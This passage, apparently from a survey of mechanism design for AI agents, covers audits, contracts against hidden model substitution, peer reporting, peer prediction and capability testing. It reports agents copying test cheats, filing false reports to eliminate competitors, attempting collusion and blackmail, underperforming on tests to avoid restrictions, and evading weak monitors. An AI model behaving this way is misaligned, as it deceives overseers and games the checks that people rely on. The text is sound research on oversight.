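A designer may also want an agent that has already broken a rule to admit it. Suppose a violation gains the agent 1, and a later audit has a 20% chance of finding it if the agent keeps quiet. If the largest possible penalty is 4, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 0.8. The agent will confess only if the penalty for confessing is no more than 0.8, but a penalty that low makes the violation worthwhile. If the penalty for a violation that the agent hid and the audit found is raised to 10, the expected penalty for keeping quiet becomes 2. A penalty of 1.5 for a confessed violation then both deters the violation and encourages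 confession. Gans and Holden prove a result of this kind, on condition that the agent can't continue without leaving evidence at little loss to itself.

All these results assume that the prospect of an audit influences the agent's choice. The experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* only partly support this assumption. In their reasoning, the agents that cheated almost always recognised the conflict, but only a third considered whether they would be caught.

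### Inspecting a hidden choice of model

A company that sells answers from its best language model can save money by secretly using a cheaper one, since customers can't see which model wrote them. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to design contracts for these customers. The customer first gets a free, rough signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection. An adaptive contract states in advance which signals lead to an inspection and how much the customer pays the company after each result.

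Once the customer has decided which signals to inspect, finding the cheapest payments is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Deciding which signals to inspect is harder, because 20 possible signals allow more than a million combinations. Saig and colleagues show how to find the best contract efficiently in two cases:

- If the provider has only a few models to choose from, the customer never needs to inspect more signals than the number of models minus one. With three models and 20 signals, that leaves 211 combinations to check.
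- If the signal and the inspection result are independent for any given model, as with two random batches of tests, and the customer wants the most expensive model, some optimal contract pays for at most one signal and one inspection result.

Both cases assume that better evaluations are relatively more likely to come from costlier models. Without an assumption like this, it is NP-hard even to find a contract within any fixed factor of the best one, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

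Saig and colleagues calculated the best contracts for two benchmarks. The first contains answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o to 805 prompts. The customer can check for free whether an answer has more than 250 characters, and can inspect it by paying 30 cents for a human to compare it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins the comparison is worth 2 dollars to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for those that win.

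The models are easier to tell apart when their answers are short. GPT-4o wins 55% of comparisons with short answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wins only 5%. For long answers, the rates are 46% and 22%. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspections cost about 3 cents per answer on average. The customer gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that always or never inspects. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract did strictly better in about 90% of the samples.

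The provider also profits, since using GPT-4o costs it about half a cent per answer and the contract pays it about 5 cents on average. The contract has to reward good results generously because the evidence is noisy and the customer can't charge the provider for bad ones.

The second benchmark tests six OpenAI models on 500 software bugs. GPT-5 fixes 65% of the bugs and GPT-5 Mini fixes 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost, so a provider is tempted to use the cheaper model, and the substitution is hard to detect. GPT-5 is only 18% more likely than GPT-5 Mini to pass two tests in a row, but 2.3 times as likely to pass ten. With the benchmark's costs of 140 for GPT-5 and 18 for GPT-5 Mini, a contract that pays only if two tests both succeed has to pay about 800 on average to make GPT-5 worthwhile for the provider. Requiring ten successes lowers this to about 220.

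The customer can save on testing by running the last eight tests only if the first two pass. In Saig and colleagues' calculations, this is the best policy while tests are cheap. As tests become more expensive, the best policy is to run the last eight only if the first two both fail, and eventually not to run them at all.

These are calculations from benchmark data, with providers assumed to pick whichever model earns them the most. No provider actually worked under the contracts.

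### Who bears the penalty

The contracts for the two benchmarks either always inspect a given signal or never do. If inspection can be random, Becker's rule applies again, with a large reward in place of a large penalty. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, the good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, the cheap model costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the free signal reveals nothing. An inspection costs the customer 1 and shows which model the provider used. If the customer always inspects and pays 1 for the good model, the two expenses use up the model's full value. If it inspects 10% of the time and pays 10 when it finds the good model, a provider using that model still receives 1 on average, but inspections cost only 0.1 on average, so the customer keeps 0.9. Inspecting 1% of the time and paying 100 leaves the customer 0.99.

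Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because the payments can exceed any real budget and would deter even a slightly risk-averse provider. They also study a version in which an inspection can only reduce the payment. The customer then pays *s* unless it finds the cheap model. If the customer inspects with probability *p*, cheating saves the provider 1 but costs it *ps* on average, so *s* must be at least 1/*p*. If the customer inspects half the time, it pays 2 for each job plus an average of 0.5 for inspections, which is more than the work is worth. The customer spends least by inspecting every time, which again leaves it with nothing.

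Rare inspection fails here because the provider can lose only its pay for the job, a kind of limit economists call limited liability. Random inspection can still save money in other cases. In another example, inspecting a signal 62.5% of the time instead of always lowers the customer's total cost from 6.6 to 6.375.

A penalty in an agent's training reward has no such limit, and the provider needn't compensate the agent for the risk. But as Gans and Holden note, a large nominal penalty may not change how the agent ranks its actions. Their model also assumes that the agent knows the audit rate, whereas an agent that learns from experience learns about the penalty only by incurring it. With audits in 0.4% of hours and a 10% chance that each finds a well-hidden violation, the agent would be penalized for about one in 2,500 violations. It could learn that flooding raises its reward long before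 it is first penalized. A provider can avoid this by auditing far more often during training than it plans to later, as long as the agent doesn't learn to tell training from later use.

The party that trains the agent must also want to penalise it. A provider has good reason to penalise an agent for faking its test results. But if flooding the database speeds up a deployer's work, the deployer won't train its agent to stop, and the other users' only recourse is to make the deployer pay.

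Monetary penalties are limited because a deployer can't pay more than it has and won't join a mechanism that puts too much at risk. The problem grows when one deployer runs many agents. Suppose a deployer has assets of 100 and gains 1 for each hour that an agent floods. If it runs a single agent, auditing just over 1% of hours is enough to deter it. If it runs 1,000 agents and they all flood at once, it gains 1,000 in an hour and can still lose only 100, so no audit rate deters it.

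The database's owner could require a deposit of 20 for each agent. Auditing just over 5% of hours would then be enough however many agents the deployer runs, but 1,000 agents would tie up 20,000. A deployer that can't afford this would have to accept more frequent audits or run fewer agents.

A fined deployer still has to give its agent an incentive to comply. If the agent also hides violations from the deployer, the deployer has the same trouble finding evidence. In a law article on governing AI agents, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The article calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support visibility and liability.

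## Using agents' reports about one another

Audits use a lot of resources largely because the auditor has to look at work it would not otherwise see. Other agents often see that work already. A marketing agent reads its rivals' product claims, and an agent that shares the database notices when its own queries slow down. A designer can let agents report one another and audit only the cases they flag.

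### What a report adds to the game

The reputation systems in CoopEval used an accurate record of past actions. When the agents write the record themselves, they will choose what to report as they choose any other action, according to how it benefits them.

Suppose the database's log shows overloads but not their source, and the designer fines an agent 1.5 whenever the other reports it for flooding. If the fine goes to the agent that made the report, each agent gains 1.5 by accusing the other, whether or not it flooded. When both do this, the fines cancel and don't deter flooding. If the fine goes to an outsider, an agent gains nothing from a report, true or false, so it stays silent if reporting takes any effort. The agents can also collude in this case. An agent that has flooded would pay up to 1.5 to avoid a report, and the other does better by accepting 0.5 to stay silent than by reporting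 it.

If a report can get a competitor banned, an agent may also benefit from filing a false one, even when nobody pays for it.

### False reports in three environments

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested peer reports in three simulated environments. Each ran for up to 15 rounds under rules adapted from real policies.

- Marketing: 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. The rules forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
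- Chatbots: 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules forbid harmful help, impersonation and misinformation.
- Fishing: 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that holds 3,000. The rules call for sustainable catches and honest reporting.

Half the agents in each group were bad actors. In some runs, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising or fishing, to create the bad agents, and on good advice and secure code to create the good ones. In other runs, they gave the good agents a friendly prompt and the bad agents a prompt that told them to win at all costs, hinted that reports could remove competitors, or explicitly told them to use reports to do so.

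Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, although they were instructed to comply. In the marketing and chatbot environments, their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. One bad agent decided to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones in both environments, so the mechanism did little to enforce the rules.

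In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the harm that overfishing does to everyone, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to report it, whereas an advertiser gains from the removal of any competitor. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishing environment, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds because most of the agents had been reported.

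The main results also held for a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. In the marketing environment, doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

In early trials of the chatbot environment, good agents also often failed to report opponents whose answers were plainly harmful, so the researchers added a reminder to every agent's prompt. They suggest that a platform could require each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds. In rare cases, bad agents attempted collusion or blackmail by asking others to report a third agent, threatening to report competitors, or proposing secret overfishing.

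### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive: the platform removes every reported agent.
- Checked: a small language model reads the reported agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire: the platform makes the same check, but if it doesn't confirm the report, the platform removes the reporter.
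- RepVote: every agent has a reliability score, and the platform checks a reported agent only when the scores behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3.
- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but false reports lower the score by more, and each one counts for more than the last.

Under Checked, an agent loses nothing by filing a false report and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes that opportunity but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate abuse. The two reliability scores are a compromise. For an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports, the RepVote score is

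(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so its report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote replaces *f* with 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The table shows the score of an agent with no confirmed reports, and how many confirmed reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote score | Confirmed reports needed | EscRepVote score | Confirmed reports needed |
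|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under RepVote, an agent can offset each lie with two true reports. If it files 100 reports and starts with the true ones, 33 can be false without its score ever falling below 2/3, compared with only 5 under EscRepVote. But agents with low scores can still trigger a check together, since two reports from agents with scores of 1/3 are enough. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis covers one agent at a time, so it leaves out coordinated attacks.

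To compare the mechanisms, the researchers plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over each run. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher is better. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned bad agents and for those explicitly told to abuse reports.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
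|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

At the same detection rate, the best mechanism wrongly removed half the share of compliant agents that the naive one did. EscRepVote was the most consistent, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. It also needed less checking than Checked did in eight of them.

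Backfire scored highest in all three environments when bad agents had explicit instructions to abuse reports, but with fine-tuned chatbot agents it scored 0.72, the lowest score of any mechanism. Backfire removes false reporters, which catches bad agents quickly if they file false reports constantly, but when false reports are less frequent, more of the agents it removes are good ones that made a mistake. Among marketing agents prompted to win at all costs, Backfire had removed about as many violators as EscRepVote by the end, but about twice the share of compliant agents.

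Small differences in these scores mean little. With fine-tuned marketing agents, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight random seeds but 3.40 over four seeds in another set of runs with the same settings.

### A language model as the judge

All these figures depend on labels from GPT-5 Mini, which read every agent's output, including its reasoning, after each run and marked the agents that broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared these labels with those of a stronger judge based on GPT-5.4, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment.

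The two judges disagree often enough to affect the error rates. GPT-5 Mini cleared 218 fishing agents, but the stronger judge classified 81 of them as violators, so some removals counted as wrongful may have been justified. The stronger judge cleared 339 chatbot agents, but GPT-5 Mini classified 60 of them as violators. The stronger judge is also a language model and may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5 Mini.

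During the runs, a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, checked the reports using the accused agent's actions and the accuser's stated reason. An agent that learned which reasons persuade this model could get false accusations confirmed. The researchers did not simulate this kind of attack.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Some reports can't be checked, because the only evidence is what the agents themselves saw. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents *peer prediction*, a method that pays agents for such reports based on how the reports compare with one another.

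The simplest way to compare two agents' reports is to pay both agents when the reports match, but this can reward lying. Suppose two agents each review a third agent's code, which is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A reviewer gets a good impression of sound code 85% of the time and of faulty code 45% of the time. These probabilities come from Miller and colleagues' example about product reviews. A reviewer with a bad impression still believes there is a 54% chance that the other has a good one, so it will report "good" if it is paid for agreement.

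Peer prediction instead treats each reviewer's report as a forecast of the other's report. The designer calculates that the other reviewer will report "good" with probability 0.71 if the first reports "good", and 0.54 if the first reports "bad". The first reviewer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the other's actual report.

| | Other reports "good" | Other reports "bad" |
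|---|---|---|
| **Reports "good"** | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| **Reports "bad"** | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with a bad impression expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it and −0.76 from lying. With a good impression, the expected scores are −0.60 and −0.67. Honest reporting by both is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody ever finds out whether the code was sound. The logarithmic score is one of several *proper scoring rules*, under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

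The designer can add a constant to the payments to make them positive, or multiply them to reward effort, without weakening the incentive to report honestly. In this example, a reviewer that reads the code and reports honestly averages −0.632, while one that says "good" without reading it averages −0.656. If the effort of reading the code is equivalent to losing 0.1 in payment, the designer has to multiply the payments by more than 4 to make reading worthwhile.

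### When every agent says the same thing

The weakness of this method is that honesty is not the only equilibrium. If one reviewer always says "good", the other scores −0.34 by saying "good" and −0.62 by saying "bad", so it does best to always say "good" too. Each then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honesty, and the designer learns nothing about the code from their reports. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, but each reviewer then scores only −0.77.

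Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show that when there are two possible signals, a designer can generally adjust the scheme so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. In the code example, the designer could use 11 reviewers and charge each of them 1 whenever the other ten all agree. A reviewer's own report doesn't affect whether it is charged, so its incentive to be honest doesn't change. Ten honest reviewers all agree by chance about 10% of the time, so the average payment is now −0.73 when everyone is honest, compared with −1.34 when everyone always says "good".

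The designer has to know the probabilities to calculate the scores. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that without this knowledge, a large class of mechanisms can't reward honesty strictly more than a scheme in which the agents agree to swap labels. If all the reviewers swap "good" and "bad", 35% of reports will be "good" instead of 65%, but a designer who doesn't know which figure to expect can't detect the swap.

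Other designs make uninformative reporting less attractive without ruling it out. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), agents that all give the same uninformative report earn nothing, less than they earn by being honest. But *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that agents paid for agreement tend to drift towards giving the same report when they judge quality on a continuous scale but report only "high" or "low".

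People also may not respond to these payments as intended. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and others in which online workers were honest more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. However, honesty took little effort in that experiment, and nobody had told the workers that it was an equilibrium.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. They had a small model estimate how likely one participant's answer was, with and without seeing a second participant's answer, rather than working out the probabilities in advance. The second participant scored well if its answer made the first's easier to predict. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost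 accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters.

Peer prediction also still worked when the gap in model size was more than 100-fold, whereas models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. In Ye and Steinhardt's work, the model that checked reports was over 100 times smaller than the agents it judged, although it was looking for broken rules rather than wrong answers.

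Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover agents that deceive independently, not agents that collude. In one test with four participants, the scores rewarded deception once at least two of them were deceptive. With a smaller scoring model, the scores still rewarded honesty when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three. Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's groups were bad, the same proportion at which the scores in the first test began to reward deception.

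The correlation between average scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Deciding whether an advertisement is misleading may be more like the humanities than mathematics.

### Using agents' beliefs to control their actions

Peer prediction rewards honest reports, but a designer usually cares about what the agents do. Bergemann and colleagues use a similar score to control actions as well. For example, suppose two agents inspect a dataset before its release. Half the time the dataset is sound, and neither agent finds a fault. Otherwise exactly one agent finds a fault, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. Each agent gains 1 by approving the dataset, whether or not it is sound, but the designer wants both agents to approve a sound dataset and reject a faulty one.

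An agent that finds no fault believes there is a 2/3 chance that the other agent found none either, while an agent that finds a fault is certain that the other found none. The designer knows these beliefs and scores each report by how well the corresponding belief predicts the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability that this belief assigns to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it assigns to the two possible reports.

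| | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports no fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that has found a fault gets 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. An agent that has found nothing expects 5/9 from saying so and 1/3 from inventing a fault. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases.

The mechanism then tells both agents to approve the dataset if neither reported a fault and to reject it otherwise. It deducts the payoff of 1 that an agent gains by approving, so hiding a fault no longer benefits the agent. An agent that disobeys receives an unlimited penalty.

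Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for any plan the agents can carry out, a mechanism of this kind can make that plan an equilibrium under two main conditions. An agent's possible types must all have different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer must be able to give rewards of any size at no cost.

The conditions are related because the penalty for lying depends on how far apart the beliefs are. The penalty equals the scale of the scores times the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example, this sum is 2/9, so multiplying the scores by 4.5 would offset a gain of 1 from lying. If the probabilities differed by only one percentage point, the scores would have to be multiplied by 5,000. If an honest agent and a treacherous one had identical beliefs about everyone else, no multiple would separate them. The designer can scale up training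 rewards without limit, but not payments from a deployer.

The designer must also know what each type believes. Peer scores can replace a check on what agents know, but the designer must still see what each agent does, since otherwise it couldn't punish disobedience.

Honesty is again only one equilibrium. In another, one agent always reports a fault, the other never does, and the agents reject every dataset. Each agent's strategy is the best response to the other's.

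### Witnesses that copy

An agent that witnesses a violation can report it or stay silent, but it can also copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to pass particular tests, and had to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

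Vaid then changed the label on the same cheat. Agents copied it much less often when it was marked as rejected, but most still did. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

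The results suggest that agents copy cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat looks like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning as a reason to copy. The record also shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails, and they still know this if the cheat is rejected.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

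Models differed greatly. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Reporting a faulty test is different from accusing a teammate, and Vaid didn't test whether agents would accuse a teammate for a reward.

Copying weakens peer reports in two ways. An agent that has copied a violation has a reason to keep quiet about it, because an investigation could expose its own. If six agents see a violation, each has a 94% chance of copying it, and those that copy never report, there is a 69% chance that nobody is left to report it. Copying can also spread cheating from one agent to the majority. In Qiu and colleagues' first test, peer scores favoured deception once half the participants were deceptive.

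If agents see one another's work before anyone has checked it, a violation may spread before the first report arrives. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying.

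## Designing for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown

The mechanisms described so far assume that the designer knows which actions an agent can take, and most also assume that the designer knows what the agent gains from each. Neither assumption is safe for a new AI system, because its goals and abilities emerge from training and it may hide them. Bergemann and colleagues built their framework for this case. They cite tests in which models deliberately did badly when they learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

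### Agents can hide ability but not fake it

In the framework, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, and what it knows or will be able to find out about the task. The agent and the mechanism then interact in three steps:

1. The agent, which knows its type, makes a report.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action. An infinitely negative reward amounts to a ban.
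3. The agent learns more about the task and chooses an action.

A report is any behaviour before deployment that affects how the designer treats the agent, such as how it performs on a test, in an interview or during a trial period. An agent misreports if it acts less able or better aligned than it is. It can do this without planning to, because retraining only the models caught misbehaving can favour models that hide their misbehaviour.

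An agent that can solve hard problems can hide that ability by failing a test on purpose, but an agent that lacks the ability can't fake it. Economists call this partial verification. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied settings where an agent's true type, such as its ability, determines which messages it can send.

How well the rule works depends on how well the test measures ability. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated to pass a test that every correct solution failed, so passing it did not prove skill. Agents may also underperform on purpose, but Bergemann and colleagues note that adding a little noise to a model can reveal abilities it was hiding, which would make this harder.

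### Honest reports and double deviations

Bergemann and colleagues extend the revelation principle to this setting. As in Myerson's version, the designer need only consider direct mechanisms in which agents report their types honestly and follow the recommendations they receive.

With partial verification, the revelation principle can fail. Suppose agents have true grades of 1, 2 or 3, and each can inflate its grade by one. The designer wants to give access only to agents with grades 2 and 3. If a reported 2 is enough, agents with grade 1 report a 2 and get in. If access requires a reported 3, agents with grade 2 report a 3 and get in, while agents with grade 1 can't. The second rule gives the right outcome, but only because agents with grade 2 lie. No mechanism in which every agent reports truthfully can achieve the same outcome.

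Green and Laffont worked out when the principle holds. Bergemann and colleagues ensure that it holds by assuming that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. This assumption is reasonable for hidden ability, since an agent that can fail on purpose can usually fail by as much as it likes. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with Partial Verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive in general, and show that partial verification can allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller that would otherwise be impossible.

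The agent acts after it reports, so the mechanism must also deter double deviations, in which an agent misreports and then disobeys. Suppose an able agent can do a job safely and gain 1, or take a dangerous shortcut and gain 3. A less able agent can only do the job safely. The designer pays a bonus of 0.5 to agents that report high ability, and fines them 4 if they take the shortcut. Agents that report low ability face no fine, since they supposedly can't take the shortcut. The able agent's payoffs are as follows.

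| | Does the job safely | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports high ability** | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Reports low ability** | 1 | 3 |

The agent gains 1.5 by lying and then taking the shortcut, but it loses if it does only one of these. The designer can remove this gain by banning the shortcut after either report, which takes nothing from agents that can't use it. More generally, the designer can ban every action that the mechanism would never recommend after a given report. This makes lying less attractive without hurting honest agents.

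### Which plans rewards can support

Suppose the designer must give an agent either a large or a small computing budget. The agent is one of two types, which value the budgets as follows.

| | Large budget | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Type A** | 10 | 4 |
| **Type B** | 7 | 5 |

Assume for now that each type can pass as the other. The designer wants to give A the large budget and B the small one, and adds a reward *p* to the small budget. A values the large budget at 10 and the small one at 4, so it is honest if *p* is at most 6. B values them at 7 and 5, so it is honest if *p* is at least 2. Any reward from 2 to 6 therefore works. The designer cannot do the opposite and give A the small budget, because A would accept it only for a reward of at least 6, and B would claim to be A for any reward above 2.

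Rewards can support a plan only if swapping the two types' budgets would not raise their total value. Under the workable plan, the types value their own budgets at 10 + 5 = 15 and would value each other's at 4 + 7 = 11. With more types, the total must also not rise under any cycle in which each type takes the next one's budget, a condition called cyclical monotonicity.

Now suppose A is the abler type and B can't pass as A. Only A can lie, so there is no cycle left to check. The designer can give B the large budget and A the small one plus a reward of at least 6. The designer can therefore carry out more plans when agents can't fake ability, as long as it can pay able agents to reveal theirs.

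Bergemann and colleagues' condition is *nested* because a similar test applies to what an agent learns after its report. Suppose the two rows of the table describe one agent that privately learns whether a task is heavy (the first row) or light (the second). Rewards can lead it to use the large budget for heavy tasks and the small one for light tasks, but not the reverse. The test for honest reports then must value each report by the best use the agent could make of the rewards that follow, including uses the designer didn't intend, which is how the condition covers double deviations. A computer can quickly check whether rewards can support a particular plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

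### Deliberate underperformance

To study underperformance, Bergemann and colleagues describe each task by a number θ, the right action, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, θ could be the amount of a resource the task needs. The agent sees θ, but the designer doesn't and can't check it later. The designer's loss from action *a* is (*a* − θ)². The agent has a bias *b* and prefers θ + *b*, so its loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². The agent's ability is the highest action it can take.

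The designer's only tool is a cap on the agent's action, such as a spending limit. For an agent with a known bias *b* of up to 1/2 and enough ability, the best cap is 1 − *b*. When this cap binds, the agent's errors range from *b* too high to *b* too low and average zero. With *b* = 0.25, the designer's average loss is 0.042, compared with 0.063 without a cap and 0.083 if the designer always chooses 1/2 without using the agent.

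Now suppose the agent's highest possible action is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. One type has a bias of 0.4 and the other 0.1.

| | Best cap for the less able type | Best cap for the abler type | Average loss if the designer knows the type | Average loss with one cap of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abler type is less biased** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| **Abler type is more biased** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.047 |

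If the more capable type is less biased, the designer can test the agent and set the cap based on its score. A capable agent that underperforms gets a cap of 0.6 instead of 0.9, so it does its best. The less capable type can't pass as the more capable one, so the designer does as well as it would with full knowledge.

If the abler type is more biased, it can underperform on the test to get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6. To prevent this, the abler type's cap must be at least as high as the other's. The designer's best option is then to give both types the same cap, 0.71, which makes the test useless.

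For a continuous range of abilities, Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing agents works as well as knowing their abilities if and only if the best cap never falls as ability rises. If bias rises with ability, no test-based schedule beats a single cap, although a single cap does as well as full knowledge when full access is best even for the most able agent. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the designer should give them a common cap and the most able agents a looser one, since the most able can prove their ability.

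Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety policies that tie deployment to tested abilities, so it matters whether the abler type is less biased. If the designer assumes that it is and sets caps of 0.6 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.064 when the assumption is wrong, which is 0.017 more than with a single cap. When the assumption is right, the average loss is 0.005 less than with a single cap. The two caps are therefore the better choice only if the designer is at least 77% sure of the assumption. Bergemann and colleagues consider both cases possible and don't say which is more likely.

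The negative result also depends on the designer using only permissions. If rewards are free, the designer can pay the abler type to reveal itself, as with the computing budgets. Charging an agent 2*b* for each unit of action then cancels its bias exactly, so it chooses θ whenever it can.

### When only the bias is unknown

If every agent can take every action, any type can pass as any other, and more biased agents would claim to be less biased. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single cap is again best, as long as no possible bias exceeds it. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Uncertainty about the bias lowers the cap because it raises the average squared bias for a given average bias.

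More uncertainty can still lower the designer's loss. With a known bias of 0.35, the best cap gives a loss of 0.065. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, the loss falls to 0.064, because the less biased agent chooses well when given freedom and the cap limits the harm from the more biased one.

Bergemann and colleagues call a smaller spread of possible biases "interpretability". This example compares two training methods with different possible results, so it doesn't show that understanding an agent can do harm. If the designer could learn whether a particular agent's bias was 0.2 or 0.5, and set the cap accordingly, the average loss would fall to 0.056.

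### Using one agent's bias against another's

With two agents, the designer may not need reports. Suppose each agent sees θ and chooses an action, and the designer wants both actions to match θ. One agent has a bias of 0.3 and the other −0.3. The designer knows only that the biases are equal and opposite, and charges each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions.

In equilibrium, the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03, whereas without the charge each would miss θ by 0.3. Each moves towards the other to reduce the charge, and both end up near θ because their biases cancel out. Raising the multiple from 4.5 to 49.5 reduces the errors to 0.003.

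Bergemann and colleagues prove a more general result for two agents whose biases are linked by a known curve. The second agent's bias must fall as the first's rises, and both must reach zero together. The rewards are more complicated if the biases aren't equal and opposite, but they still depend only on the difference between the actions. In equilibrium, that difference reveals both biases. The equilibrium is unique, so the agents can't settle on a worse one.

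The method fails if the designer is wrong about how the biases are related. With the charge of 4.5, agents with biases of 0.3 and −0.1 choose θ + 0.12 and θ + 0.08. If both have a bias of 0.3, both choose θ + 0.3. They agree and pay nothing, so the designer sees no sign of a problem. Two copies of the same model probably share their biases, so they are a poor choice for this mechanism. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases have no known relationship.

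### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

A weak model may not know the right action but may still be able to detect a stronger model's bias, for example by reading its reasoning. In Bergemann and colleagues' last example, a monitor sees the stronger agent's bias *b* but not θ. The monitor has a bias *w* of its own, so it wants the action θ + *w*. The designer can give it one of three powers:

- Approval: it either lets the agent act freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2.
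- Permissions: it chooses which actions the agent may take.
- Rewards: it chooses the agent's reward for each action.

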